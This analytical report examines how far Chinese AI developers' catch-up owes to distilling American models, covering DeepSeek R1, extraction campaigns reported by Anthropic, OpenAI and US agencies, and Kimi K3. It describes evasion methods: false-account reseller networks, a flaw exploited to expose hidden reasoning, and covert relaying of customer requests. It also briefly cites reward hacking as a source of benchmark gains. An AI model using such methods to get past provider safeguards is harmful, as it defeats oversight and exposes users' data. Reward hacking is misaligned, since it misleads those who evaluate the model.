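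R1's low cost is also weak evidence of distillation. FDD suggests that DeepSeek may have saved on training by drawing on more advanced Western models. But 101,000 of the 147,000 GPU-hours behind the $294,000 figure went to R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning without examples. A good collection of o1's reasoning would have let DeepSeek avoid that expense. The figures are DeepSeek's own and cover only computing time, at an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour.

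R1-Zero's weights are public, and the model's behaviour makes it less likely that DeepSeek fine-tuned it on o1's solutions without saying so in the paper. Its reasoning is hard to read and can switch between Chinese and English in the middle of an argument. A model fine-tuned on o1's polished solutions should be easier to read and should rarely switch languages.

### What OpenAI's text could have given V3

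A more plausible version of the accusation is that OpenAI's text improved V3, and that R1 benefited because DeepSeek built it on the same base model. OpenAI's leading model for most of V3's development was GPT-4o, which solved only 9.3 percent of the AIME problems, or 13.4 percent when researchers took the most common of its 64 answers to each one. Training on GPT-4o's output could hardly have enabled V3 to solve 78 percent, so it would leave most of R1's mathematical ability unexplained.

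Text from OpenAI's models in V3-Base's pretraining data might help explain why the reinforcement learning worked so well. DeepSeek's researchers credit V3-Base's early successes to the large amount of mathematics and code in that data, which included many worked solutions. OpenAI's models had probably written some of these. Without them, R1-Zero might have started well below 15.6 percent, learned more slowly and perhaps finished lower. Measuring the difference would require pretraining V3-Base again without any AI-written pages, and reliably finding those pages among its 14.8 trillion training tokens would be very difficult.

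Whether or not this indirect help mattered, any developer that trained on web pages from 2023 and 2024 received some of it, including developers in the United States. OpenAI could not have prevented it by closing DeepSeek's accounts, because OpenAI's customers had already published the answers.

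## The extraction campaigns reported in 2026

OpenAI's February memo about DeepSeek gave hardly any figures. Anthropic gave many more over the following months, and in September it attributed about 190 million exchanges with Claude to five Chinese developers. At a plausible length per exchange, these would contain much less text than a developer uses for pretraining, but far more than most post-training datasets. Nearly all the figures come from the companies that own the models, and outsiders have not been able to check them. A Reuters review of Chinese documents, which does not depend on those companies' data, confirms that Chinese developers train on American models' answers but offers little evidence about secret campaigns.

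### How developers collect the answers

Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so developers there usually go through resellers, often called transfer stations. A reseller runs many accounts under false identities and passes on its customers' requests, which hides who is asking. When the provider closes one account, the reseller switches to another. In February Anthropic described a network that ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with unrelated ones. Many of a reseller's customers may just want to use Claude at work. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a report from the Washington research group SCSP, cautions that using a reseller does not prove that a customer is distilling.

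The prompts are better evidence. In an example Anthropic published, the customer tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and give complete reasoning for its conclusions. Anyone might send that once, but Anthropic became suspicious when variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill. A business that processes documents with Claude also sends one prompt repeatedly, but it has no obvious reason to spread the work across hundreds of accounts.

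A developer can also get Claude's answers without sending any prompts, by buying customer conversations that some resellers save and sell. Anthropic's September report *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes how the Chinese company SenseTime bought such transcripts from data vendors. It also describes a reseller that MiniMax ran through a shell company. The service offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, not MiniMax's own, so Anthropic inferred that MiniMax had set it up to harvest conversations. That is plausible, though MiniMax could also have run it to profit from reselling popular American models.

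### The disclosures of February and June

On February 12, 2026, Google reported a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts meant to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English, according to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*. Eleven days later, Anthropic made its first disclosure, which covered 16 million exchanges. It attributed about 13 million of them to MiniMax, aimed at coding and tool use, and 3.4 million to Moonshot, aimed at those skills as well as data analysis, computer vision and operating a computer.

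DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges concentrated on reasoning and grading. In some, DeepSeek asked Claude to rewrite politically sensitive questions so that they would be safe under Chinese censorship. Anthropic thinks DeepSeek wanted these rewrites to train its own models to steer conversations away from subjects such as dissidents and party leaders.

Anthropic based its attributions on IP addresses, request metadata and the infrastructure behind the accounts, and in some cases other companies had seen the same actors. It traced the metadata to particular researchers at DeepSeek and matched it to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. The timing of MiniMax's campaign also fitted the company's public product plans. Anthropic released a new Claude model while it was still watching MiniMax's accounts, and within 24 hours MiniMax had moved nearly half its traffic to that model. A distiller has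 good reason to switch at once, whereas a company running a product would usually test a new model before moving so much work to it.

In a letter to the Senate dated June 10, Anthropic accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of a larger campaign. Anthropic counted more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between April 22 and June 5, according to a Reuters report on Euronext. That is about 640,000 a day. The targets included software engineering and long tasks that a model carries out on its own. Anthropic warned that distillation would help China match Mythos Preview's abilities sooner. But in September it reported that it had seen no attempts against Mythos, which is not available to the general public. The operators must therefore have been distilling weaker models.

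### The joint advisory

Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, sent federal agencies a memo on April 23 accusing actors based mainly in China of distilling American models through proxy accounts. A presidential memorandum of June 5 told agencies to work with companies against the practice.

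On September 8, the NSA, CISA and FBI wrote that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens in millions of exchanges with Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". The Next Web pointed out that this wording is hedged, and that being aware of the extraction is less than directing it.

The agencies also listed the models that each developer had allegedly used. According to the agencies, DeepSeek distilled twelve models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But R1 came out in January 2025, and at least eight of the twelve came out after that, including Claude 3.7, Grok 4 and GPT-5. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, after the period the agencies gave. The agencies may have meant the updated versions of R1 and V3 that DeepSeek released during 2025. If so, most of the list doesn't help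 explain how the original R1 matched OpenAI's o1.

OpenAI's o1, the most likely source if R1 copied its reasoning, is not on the list. The skills DeepSeek allegedly distilled include writing, legal work, answering questions and agentic tasks, but not mathematics. This fits DeepSeek's account of how R1 learned mathematics.

CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* counts 18 entries in the list for Moonshot. One is gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model that anyone can download, so Moonshot would not have needed an account to distill it. Two others, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Image and Nano Banana, are the same model under different names. The list also includes Claude Fable 5, which the agencies say Moonshot used to train Kimi K3.

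### Anthropic's figures from September

Anthropic's September report gives much higher counts than its earlier disclosures. It attributes 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, with a peak of nearly 3 million in a day. This period overlaps with the one in the June letter, so the two figures should not be added. The report attributes 23 million exchanges to Moonshot over the same three months and 12.1 million to DeepSeek over 14 days in July, about 80 times DeepSeek's total in the February disclosure. It also attributes 3.4 million to Z.ai over 17 days in June and July, and 400,000 to the phone maker Xiaomi, which develops the MiMo models, over 20 days in March and April. SCSP's October report still used a total of 44.8 million from the February and June disclosures, less than a third of Anthropic's new figure for Alibaba alone.

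According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek had found a new source of prompts in their own customers' requests. When a customer sent a request to Kimi, Moonshot would silently forward it to Claude and return Claude's answer as Kimi's. Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests this way in one ten-day period and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. DeepSeek did the same with requests from selected customers who used its models through coding tools such as Claude Code. Some of the forwarded requests contained confidential material, including working passwords for a Russian government database.

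Relaying saved the developers much of the work of finding realistic prompts. It could also have misled people who tried Kimi or DeepSeek through the developer's own service, because some of the answers they judged came from Claude. Tests that run the published weights on other computers avoid this problem.

Xiaomi answered its customers with its own models, then ran the saved conversations through Claude to produce training data. Most of this traffic began when a free trial of Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Pro model was ending. Anthropic suspects that Xiaomi offered and extended the trial partly to collect conversations from developers abroad.

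Z.ai used most of its exchanges with Claude over ten days in June to clean up reasoning traces that it had already extracted. It also had Claude grade answers, filter training data and write new tasks with solutions and tests. Before releasing GLM-5.3, Z.ai targeted the hacking skills of another American company's best model and had Claude Opus 4.6 grade that model's answers.

The September report also makes a more direct claim about training than the February disclosure did. Anthropic wrote that Alibaba turned Claude's reasoning into fine-tuning data for Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. It did not explain how it knew, but it could have learned what developers did with the text they collected from their other requests to Claude. Alibaba used Claude to help build its internal training infrastructure, and SenseTime had Claude write its distillation pipeline and then launch and monitor training runs.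 These requests would be stronger evidence than account records, but Anthropic has not published them.

### OpenAI's accusation against Moonshot

OpenAI reported its own case on September 30. It had noticed low-level activity on July 1, and the activity grew over the following weeks. On July 24 and 25, 4,000 users sent 16,000 prompts that fitted the same pattern. The number of suspicious users had reached 15,000 by July 28, when OpenAI stopped the campaign. These users had exploited a flaw, which OpenAI has since fixed, to make the models reproduce their hidden reasoning as visible text.

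OpenAI said that people working on behalf of Moonshot were behind a "core cluster" of the activity, but that it was unclear whether all the activity was connected. Johnson (2026) noted in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that OpenAI gave no technical evidence for the attribution and declined to share more "for security reasons". Anthropic had already accused Moonshot of using a similar technique in the same months, which makes OpenAI's account more credible. But American developers exchange information about these campaigns, so the two companies may not have reached their conclusions independently.

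The 16,000 prompts are few compared with Anthropic's millions, but full reasoning traces are unusually valuable. Muennighoff and colleagues greatly improved a student model with only 1,000 of them.

### How much text the exchanges contain

Anthropic counts exchanges, while developers usually measure training data in tokens. The conversion depends on the average length of an exchange, which Anthropic has not published. A range of 2,000 to 10,000 tokens is reasonable, since answers with full reasoning in the OpenThoughts 3 dataset averaged more than 8,000. For Alibaba's campaign in the June letter, this gives

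$$28.8\ \text{million} \times 2{,}000 = 57.6\ \text{billion tokens}$$

at the low end and 288 billion at the high end. Moonshot pretrained Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens, so Alibaba's exchanges would amount to between 0.4 and 1.9 percent of that. The same calculation for other campaigns gives:

| Developer and date of Anthropic's disclosure | Exchanges | Tokens | Share of Kimi K2's pretraining text |
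|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, February | 150,000 | 0.3–1.5 billion | 0.002–0.01% |
| MiniMax, February | 13 million | 26–130 billion | 0.2–0.8% |
| Alibaba, June | 28.8 million | 58–288 billion | 0.4–1.9% |
| DeepSeek, September | 12.1 million | 24–121 billion | 0.2–0.8% |
| Moonshot, September | 23 million | 46–230 billion | 0.3–1.5% |
| Alibaba, September | 151 million | 302–1,510 billion | 1.9–9.7% |

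None of these amounts could replace pretraining, but post-training needs much less text. The post-training dataset OpenThoughts 3 has about 10 billion tokens, and Alibaba's 28.8 million exchanges would contain 6 to 29 times as many.

DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would make up only 3 to 15 percent of OpenThoughts 3. They could have helped with one or two skills but could not have supplied most of a frontier model's post-training. They would also have been cheap. At $15 per million tokens, Anthropic's list price for the output of its mid-sized Sonnet models in 2025, 1.5 billion tokens cost $22,500. The NSA, CISA and FBI call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out distilled data, but adding $22,500 would barely have changed the total. DeepSeek's later 12.1 million exchanges, however, would contain at least twice as many tokens as OpenThoughts 3.

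The number of exchanges can be much larger than the number of separate examples. A coding agent sends a new request after almost every step, and each request repeats the conversation so far. If a typical task takes 50 requests, and Anthropic counts each as an exchange, 28.8 million exchanges cover 576,000 tasks. That is still almost six times as many tasks as Raoof and colleagues needed for a large gain on agent benchmarks.

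Many exchanges also produced no text for a student model to imitate, because developers were using Claude to grade answers, clean up data, serve customers or write software. Anthropic's counts leave out traffic it didn't detect and transcripts that developers bought from resellers. The figures are therefore a minimum for how much the developers used Claude, but a maximum for how much training text they got from the exchanges Anthropic counted.

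### The Reuters review of Chinese documents

Reuters journalists read more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. In November they reported, in a story carried by AsiaOne as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), that in China distillation of American models began as an academic experiment and has spread to industry. Companies there now build software to automate it and employ specialists to prepare the training material.

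In an April 2025 paper, Alibaba researchers described using OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese. They refined and scored the answers, then trained smaller Qwen models on them. In February 2026, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the food-delivery company Meituan reported using GPT-4o to write plans for teams of AI agents working on programming problems. They used the plans to help train a smaller model to organise such teams. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the approach is attractive because a developer short of computing power can pay for one expensive answer and use it many times.

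In an earlier review of more than 80 papers and patents, Reuters found that Chinese military researchers had trained defence systems on outputs from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. AsiaOne published the findings in August in *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026).

The Alibaba paper is good evidence that one of the six accused developers has trained models on OpenAI's output, because its own researchers reported it. But the paper is about smaller models, and the teacher models were well behind the frontier by 2026. The researchers also described their method openly, so the paper cannot confirm Anthropic's claim that Alibaba used thousands of false accounts to extract Claude's reasoning. Companies rarely publish full training details for their best models, so even a thorough search of public documents would probably miss such a campaign.

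Reuters also found that the Chinese government encourages distillation as a way to make AI cheaper, especially for manufacturers. The documents contain no instruction to distil American models. These findings are more consistent with the agencies' cautious wording about awareness than with a campaign directed from Beijing.

### Replies from China and the accusers' interests

The accused developers have said very little. Alibaba did not immediately answer Reuters' questions about the June letter, and none of the six companies in the advisory responded to requests for comment.

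Chinese officials have said more. The Chinese embassy in Washington called the April memo "pure slander", according to PC Gamer. In July China's commerce ministry replied that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, as CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026) reported. Some certainly have. Thinking Machines and Cursor both used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, though Moonshot had published that model's weights for others to use. The ministry's reply fairly answers objections to distillation in general, but it does not address the false accounts. After the September advisory, an embassy spokesman, Liu Chang, called the allegations a deliberate attack on China's AI development.

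Anthropic has a commercial reason to want the government's help. Osmonbekov (2026) wrote in Fortune that the dispute with Alibaba raised the question, ahead of Anthropic's planned stock-market listing, of whether a frontier developer can defend its lead. Blaming fraud for a rival's progress may reassure investors that the rival could not have managed it alone. It could also alarm them, since it means a competitor can obtain much of what makes Claude valuable through an ordinary account. So Anthropic's interest does not clearly favour exaggeration.

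Critics also point to how the accusers got their own training data. Anthropic agreed in September 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over more than seven million pirated books, and OpenAI faces a dozen copyright cases in New York. These cases affect how much sympathy the companies deserve, but not whether their figures for the extraction campaigns are right.

Other American companies have resisted a broad response. On July 24 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, published a letter that Meta, Microsoft, Dell and Hugging Face also signed, according to Caixin (2026). The signatories asked policymakers to distinguish legitimate distillation from unauthorised data collection, and to address the latter with targeted legal and commercial measures. These companies also have interests at stake, since Nvidia sells chips to developers of every kind and Meta released an open-weight model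 in August whose training relied on distillation.

### Evidence that remains unpublished

Anthropic and OpenAI have not released the logs that link accounts to particular developers. Anthropic's one published example from February only approximates the prompts it saw. Neither company has said how many tokens the accused developers received or what share they trained on. Anthropic says that in its own experiments, distillation produced significant gains from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected, including gains in biology and hacking from exchanges that contained little about either. It gave no scores, student model sizes or amounts of data, so other researchers cannot compare these experiments with published ones.

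The companies have good reasons to withhold some of this. Logs contain customers' private conversations, and fully explaining how Anthropic identified the developers would help them hide better next time. A court could examine such records in confidence, but the companies have lobbied Washington instead of suing. A Chinese specialist in intellectual-property compliance told Caixin that they chose lobbying because neither American nor Chinese law defines distillation clearly enough to support a case.

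## How much of the catch-up distillation explains

Nobody outside the accused developers knows how much their models gained from distilling closed ones. The public evidence suggests that distillation saves them some months, mostly by improving post-training, and that without it they would probably be up to a year behind the frontier. That benefit is substantial but smaller than US agencies claim. Moonshot's Kimi K3 is the best case for testing the agencies' claim, because a White House official named the model it was supposedly copied from.

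### Estimates from officials and researchers

The NSA, CISA and FBI infer from the scale of the campaigns that distillation is the core of the accused developers' strategy. They say it significantly shortens development and lowers its cost, but do not say by how much. In a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, a US official called distillation the main reason for the narrowing gap, while two insiders called it one factor among several. None of the three gave a figure. Even SCSP, whose report is about the harm distillation does, accepts that benchmark scores cannot separate Chinese engineering gains from gains due to distillation.

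Distillation's share of the catch-up is hard to isolate, partly because its effect depends on the other causes. A developer needs a good base model, good starting examples and a lot of reinforcement learning, and a model that lacks any one of these may be poor, so each could seem to explain most of the result. A more useful question is how much longer the lag would be without distillation.

Epoch AI's April 2026 essay *Keeping up with the GPTs* comes closest to quantifying the effect of distillation. It estimates that distillation could let a developer get very close to the frontier's broad abilities with several times less computing power, though probably not ten times less. For comparison, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. One piece of evidence is Olmo 3, an open model from the American research institute Ai2, which beat the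 best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only one part of its training recipe, so it accounts for at most a sixfold saving. Another is OpenAI's distilled GPT-5 mini, which is probably several times smaller than GPT-5, yet human voters preferred the larger model only about 56 percent of the time.

Savings on individual benchmarks can be much larger than the broad estimate. Qwen models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 reached MATH scores that would otherwise have required orders of magnitude more pretraining, but the saving on the science test GPQA Diamond was only severalfold. The essay describes its evidence as patchy and gives the broad estimate more weight than the MATH result.

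A rough calculation converts computing power into months. Suppose that the frontier improves each year by as much as a tenfold increase in computing power would improve it, counting both larger training runs and better methods. A developer with $g$ times less computing power is then behind by

$$12 \times \log_{10} g\ \text{months}$$

Assuming a tenfold improvement each year, a developer with a tenfold disadvantage in computing power lags by 12 months. If distillation makes its computing power go three times as far, the disadvantage shrinks to 3.3 and the lag to about six months. If it goes five times as far, the lag is under four months. These results fit the measured lag of three to seven months, but the yearly rate of improvement is only an assumption. The calculation also ignores the followers' other efforts to catch up. If those help too, distillation saves less than the six to eight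 months calculated here.

In *Open models recap*, a July 2026 podcast with the open-model researcher Florian Brand, Lambert put the benefit lower. He thinks Chinese developers use samples from Claude or GPT to start their own data collection in a niche where those models are unusually good, and gain a few months in that niche. He also thinks the benefit is shrinking. A few years ago, fine-tuning on a million records of a frontier model at work might have brought a developer close to the frontier, but now it only prepares a model for reinforcement learning.

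Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, argued instead that reinforcement learning makes distillation more valuable, because a developer can use the strongest closed models to grade its own model's attempts. Lambert again objected to the expense, recalling that Thinking Machines' final run involved 20 to 40 million attempts. He added that Fable would be a slow grader and perhaps no better than a specialised one.

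The expense may be less of an obstacle than Lambert suggests. If each attempt is 50,000 tokens long and the grader costs $3 per million input tokens, Moonshot's price for K3, then grading 30 million attempts costs $4.5 million. Fable would cost more, but a company that trains models of K3's size might still pay it. The number of requests is a bigger obstacle. Even if all 23 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Moonshot in September had been for grading, they would have covered about one such run.

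The researcher Gavin Leech tried to divide up the credit for K3. In a guess that Mowshowitz quotes, he attributed K3's unusually large benchmark gains to these causes:

| Cause | Share |
|---|---|
| Training aimed at benchmarks | 25% |
| Training aimed at popular uses, with shallow generalisation | 20% |
| Cheating and reward hacking | 20% |
| Distillation from Claude | 15% |
| Improvements that carry over to unfamiliar tasks | 10% |
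| New methods that Western developers did not already have | 10% |

Leech attributes only 3 of the 15 points for distillation to imitating Claude's answers, and the other 12 to using frontier models to grade or select training examples that Moonshot's own models wrote. This could be right even if Lambert is right about reinforcement learning, because selecting examples for fine-tuning takes far fewer judgements than reinforcement learning does. But these are one person's guesses about K3's *excess* performance on benchmarks, and they don't cover why Moonshot was near the frontier in the first place.

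Mowshowitz wrote that distillation from Claude clearly explains part of K3's performance, but nowhere near all of it. He pointed out that Moonshot would distill even if doing so helped only a little, so the existence of a campaign is weak evidence of how much it helped. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works at OpenAI, did not think distillation could explain away K3's performance. He had used K3 for programming and found it about as good as the best public models of early 2026. His judgement is more credible than the same claim from Moonshot would be, because OpenAI has for years accused Chinese developers of distillation.

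### Kimi K3 and the accusation against Moonshot

K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which made it the largest open-weight model when Moonshot released it. It is a mixture-of-experts model, so each token passes through only a few of its specialised parts, called experts. According to Moonshot's model card, K3 uses 16 of its 896 experts per token, or 104 billion parameters. Moonshot also designed two new components, Kimi Delta Attention and Attention Residuals, to improve how information moves through long texts and between the model's layers.

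Moonshot says these changes, together with better data and training methods, made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient as its earlier model, Kimi K2, at turning computing power into ability. No outsider has checked the figure. If Anthropic and OpenAI made similar improvements over the same period, these gains did not help Moonshot catch up with them. Leech thought Western developers already had most of K3's new techniques or close equivalents. Still, a company that only copied a rival's answers would not have needed to redesign its model this way.

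Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot on July 22, 2026, of distilling Claude Fable to develop K3. CyberScoop's *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable* quotes him as saying that Moonshot had built an internal platform for distilling American models, which let it switch quickly between access methods to avoid detection. He did not explain how the government knew this. The agencies' September advisory repeated the accusation but did not say how much Fable data Moonshot had extracted.

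OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was more cautious. He called K3 "pretty good" and said it was "too early" to tell whether Moonshot had distilled OpenAI's models, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation*. He was speaking only about OpenAI's models, so he did not contradict Kratsios. OpenAI later said the suspicious activity in its own case began on July 1, about three weeks before the interview, and it may still have been investigating at the time.

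K3's overall ability was about what one would expect from earlier Chinese models. Its preliminary score on the Epoch Capabilities Index fell exactly on the Chinese trend line, and Mowshowitz thought its practical performance might be no better than expected for a Kimi model of its size. A large, sudden benefit from Fable should have put K3 above the line. Its later score was two or three points higher, but a change in the scale could explain the increase.

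The trend line is much weaker evidence about distillation in general. If Chinese developers have been distilling American models since late 2024, as the agencies allege, the models used to draw the line already reflect any gains from distillation. K3 could then be exactly on trend even if much of its capability came from closed models.

### Whether Fable came out in time

Moonshot launched K3 on July 16 or 17, depending on the report. Fable was available by June, when the US restricted it, and CyberScoop still called it "recently-released" on July 22. Moonshot therefore probably had a few weeks with Fable before the launch, or a couple of months at most.

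This was too late for pretraining, because K3's training text reportedly ends in early 2026 and pretraining a model this large takes months. Fable could have contributed only to a later stage.

A few weeks would have been enough for fine-tuning. Muennighoff and colleagues fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on 1,000 reasoning traces in about 7 GPU-hours. K3 uses a little over three times as many parameters per token, so fine-tuning it on a million traces of the same length would take about 22,500 GPU-hours, or less than a day on 1,000 GPUs. Training very large models is less efficient, so the real time would be longer, but it would probably still be days.

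The reinforcement learning that normally follows takes longer. Moonshot would have had to collect Fable's answers quickly and then finish the reinforcement learning by mid-July, or add the answers between two rounds of it, as DeepSeek did with R1's own examples. MiniMax moved this quickly when Anthropic released a new Claude model. Earlier Claude models are a more likely source for most of the distilled text, because Moonshot could have used them for much longer. The agencies' list for Moonshot includes Claude Sonnet 3.7, Sonnet 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5.

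The activity that OpenAI saw peak on July 24 and 25 cannot have contributed to K3's launch results, because K3's model card lists outside test results from July 23. Moonshot planned to publish the weights by July 27, which in theory left two days to train on the new text, but any reasoning that the users extracted that week is more likely to have gone into Kimi K3.1 Pro, which came out in October.

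### What K3 is good and bad at

Some of K3's habits suggest that it trained on Claude's text. One user found that it called itself Claude about one time in ten. Others noticed that its reasoning tends to end with decisions about formatting, as Claude's does. Jan Betley, an AI researcher, reported that both models give a lower probability that the AI bubble will burst when the question is about investing in Anthropic. In August 2026 researchers also found that some models' reasoning resembles that of American models. But Gudibande and colleagues found in 2023 that a student model can learn a teacher's style without gaining much of its ability, so these habits are better evidence that Moonshot distilled Claude than of how much it gained by doing so.

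Gaps in K3's abilities might be more informative. A student model should be weak wherever its teacher refuses to answer or hides its reasoning. A security researcher quoted by Mowshowitz was disappointed that K3 did worse than Grok 4.5 on most of his security tests. K3 did better on another private test, scoring near GPT-5.5 but a level below GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's best model at the time. K3 may lag in security because Fable refuses many hacking tasks, so Moonshot could not collect good examples of them.

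Fable's safeguards are strict. Moonshot ran Fable on 80 internal coding tasks, some of them about security. Fable refused one, and 13 others triggered a fallback, in which a less capable model apparently takes over.

K3's biology results are evidence against this explanation. Fable also refused most of the requests in GeneBench-Pro, OpenAI's test of judgement in computational biology, yet K3 did better on it than Claude Opus and GPT-5.5. If refusals had weakened K3 at hacking, they should have weakened it at biology too. Anthropic's own experiments are further evidence against the explanation, because student models improved at both hacking and biology after training on largely unrelated exchanges. More simply, Moonshot may have left hacking out of K3's training data, or K3 may be weaker at the long chains of reasoning needed to find a software flaw.

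Mathematics offers even less support. Moonshot's model card reports these scores, in percent:

| Test | Kimi K3 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| MathVision (mathematics with images) | 94.3 | 94.8 | 95.8 |
| CritPt (research-level physics) | 23.4 | 28.6 | 32.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (academic questions) | 43.5 | 53.3 | 44.5 |
| SWE-Marathon (long software tasks) | 42.0 | 35.0 | 39.0 |
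| BrowseComp (difficult web searches) | 91.2 | 88.0 | 90.4 |

MathVision is the only mathematics test on the card, and K3 nearly matches Fable on it. The agencies list mathematics among the skills Moonshot distilled. K3 trails Fable on research-level physics, where long hidden reasoning probably matters most, but a weaker base model or less reinforcement learning would produce the same gap.

K3 also scored higher than Fable on 13 of the 33 reasoning, coding and agentic tests for which the card gives both scores. That would be surprising if K3 had learned mainly by copying Fable. But some of the leads are tiny, and Moonshot chose the tests. Fable also used fallbacks on 35 percent of the SWE-Marathon tasks, which may have lowered its score. The same fallbacks would have given a distiller worse examples to learn from, so learning from Fable probably contributed little to K3's high score on that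 test.

### Pretraining and post-training

If distillation matters a lot, post-training should be closer to the frontier than pretraining, because developers use most of the text they collect from closed models in post-training. K3 seems to fit this. Ryan Greenblatt estimated that its pretraining was about eight months behind, based on the mathematics it can do without writing out its working. By that measure K3 was about halfway between Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.5, though he credited it with some other advantages. Mowshowitz, who put the whole model four to six months behind, thought the post-training was closer to the frontier partly because of distillation.

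These figures suggest that Moonshot closed its gap with the frontier by two to four months after pretraining. Distillation could account for more than that if Moonshot would otherwise have fallen further behind during post-training, or for less if other things also helped. This estimate is imprecise because it subtracts one person's rough estimate from another's, but it is close to Lambert's few months and below the six to eight months calculated from computing power.

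Other causes could produce the same pattern. A developer with few chips falls behind most in pretraining, which needs a very large run on a very large model. It can catch up more easily in post-training by adopting published methods or buying ready-made practice tasks. Benchmarks also mostly measure skills that post-training develops. One user whom Mowshowitz quotes found K3 near the frontier at programming, especially design work, but much further behind in writing and obscure knowledge. A weaker base model with good post-training would be expected to show these results, whether or not the post-training involved Claude.

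Fine-tuning is also not the main source of these models' abilities. According to Lambert, Kimi K2.5 was fine-tuned on text, then trained with reinforcement learning on coding, vision, reasoning and agentic tasks together. Z.ai ran three rounds of reinforcement learning after fine-tuning GLM-5. Brand adds that fine-tuning shapes how a model behaves, while its strong abilities come from reinforcement learning. Sequoia Capital gives distillation more credit, arguing that it shortens the costly last step from a strong base model to a nearly frontier one. Even so, the developer has to build the strong base model first.

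### Developers that have not been accused

If distilling closed models is the main cause of the catch-up, developers with similar resources that don't distill them should be much further behind. At first sight they are. In July 2026 Lambert and Brand placed no American developer among the leading open-weight ones or their close competitors. They described Thinking Machines' trillion-parameter Inkling as decent but below the frontier, and did not yet count Nvidia's Nemotron models as close competitors. In December the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was still well behind Kimi K3.1 Pro.

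These developers differ from Moonshot in other ways, though. Inkling is about a third of K3's size, and Thinking Machines designed it mainly for customers to train further. Lambert also stresses that training models people really use takes a lot of practice, which several of the American teams are only now getting. Ai2 is a research institute that makes much smaller models. Nvidia and Amazon can afford far more chips than Moonshot, so a shortage of computing power cannot explain their position, but neither company depends on having the best language model.

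The unaccused developers have also trained on other models' outputs. Inkling's fine-tuning began with text from Kimi K2.5, and Ai2 used distillation to train Olmo 3. Sequoia Capital describes a chain in which Chinese developers allegedly extract ability from American models and publish open weights, which American developers then legally build on. If that is right, some of the ability of American open-weight models also comes from Claude and GPT, and comparing accused with unaccused developers understates how much distillation contributes.

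Lambert and Brand instead argued from the same openness that good text from a strong model is not enough to match that model. Anyone can download GLM or Kimi models and collect their full reasoning, yet American developers had not quickly matched these models. This is a good argument that a teacher is not sufficient, but a teacher might still be necessary, or Claude's outputs might provide something that the open-weight models' outputs do not.

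K3 outscored models from Google, Meta and SpaceX, all of which have large computing resources. Copying Anthropic could explain this, which would support the strong claim. But large American companies often fall behind for reasons of their own, and K3 trailed Anthropic and OpenAI by about as much as observers expected from earlier Chinese models.

Meituan, the Chinese food-delivery company, would be a better comparison with Moonshot. It hires from the same labour market and is not among the six developers the agencies accused. Brand says it very likely trained its latest LongCat model entirely on Chinese chips, and he and Lambert consider the LongCat models very strong, though less popular with developers than Kimi or GLM. But some Meituan researchers used GPT-4o to write training data. No developer near the frontier is known to have avoided closed models' text altogether, so there is no clean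 control group.

### Size, chips, research and talent

Distillation may help the followers keep up, but it can explain why the gap has *narrowed* only if its use has grown. Anthropic's counts suggest that it grew a great deal between February and September 2026, although better detection may account for some of the increase. Several other inputs also grew in that period.

The simplest alternative explanation is size. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which is at the upper end of Mowshowitz's estimated range for Claude Opus and near the lower end of his range for Mythos. He thinks K3's size explains many of its gains, and that it will be a while before Moonshot can make such a jump again.

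A model that large needs chips, and Lambert thinks that Chinese developers' access to Nvidia chips abroad increased massively in the six to nine months before K3. He calls all of this smuggling, though Chinese companies could legally rent many chips in other countries at the time. KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026) cites a report in The Information that Nvidia chips outside China were decisive for developing K3. In the same statement as the distillation accusation, Kratsios claimed that Moonshot had used servers with Nvidia's advanced GB300 chips, some of them possibly in Thailand. If he was right about both the distillation and the chips, K3 is poor evidence that distillation let Moonshot do without good hardware.

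Chinese developers can also use a larger share of their chips for research and training because they serve far fewer customers than OpenAI or Anthropic. As Huawei and others supply more domestic chips, developers can use those to generate the attempts for reinforcement learning, leaving more of their Nvidia chips for adjusting the weights.

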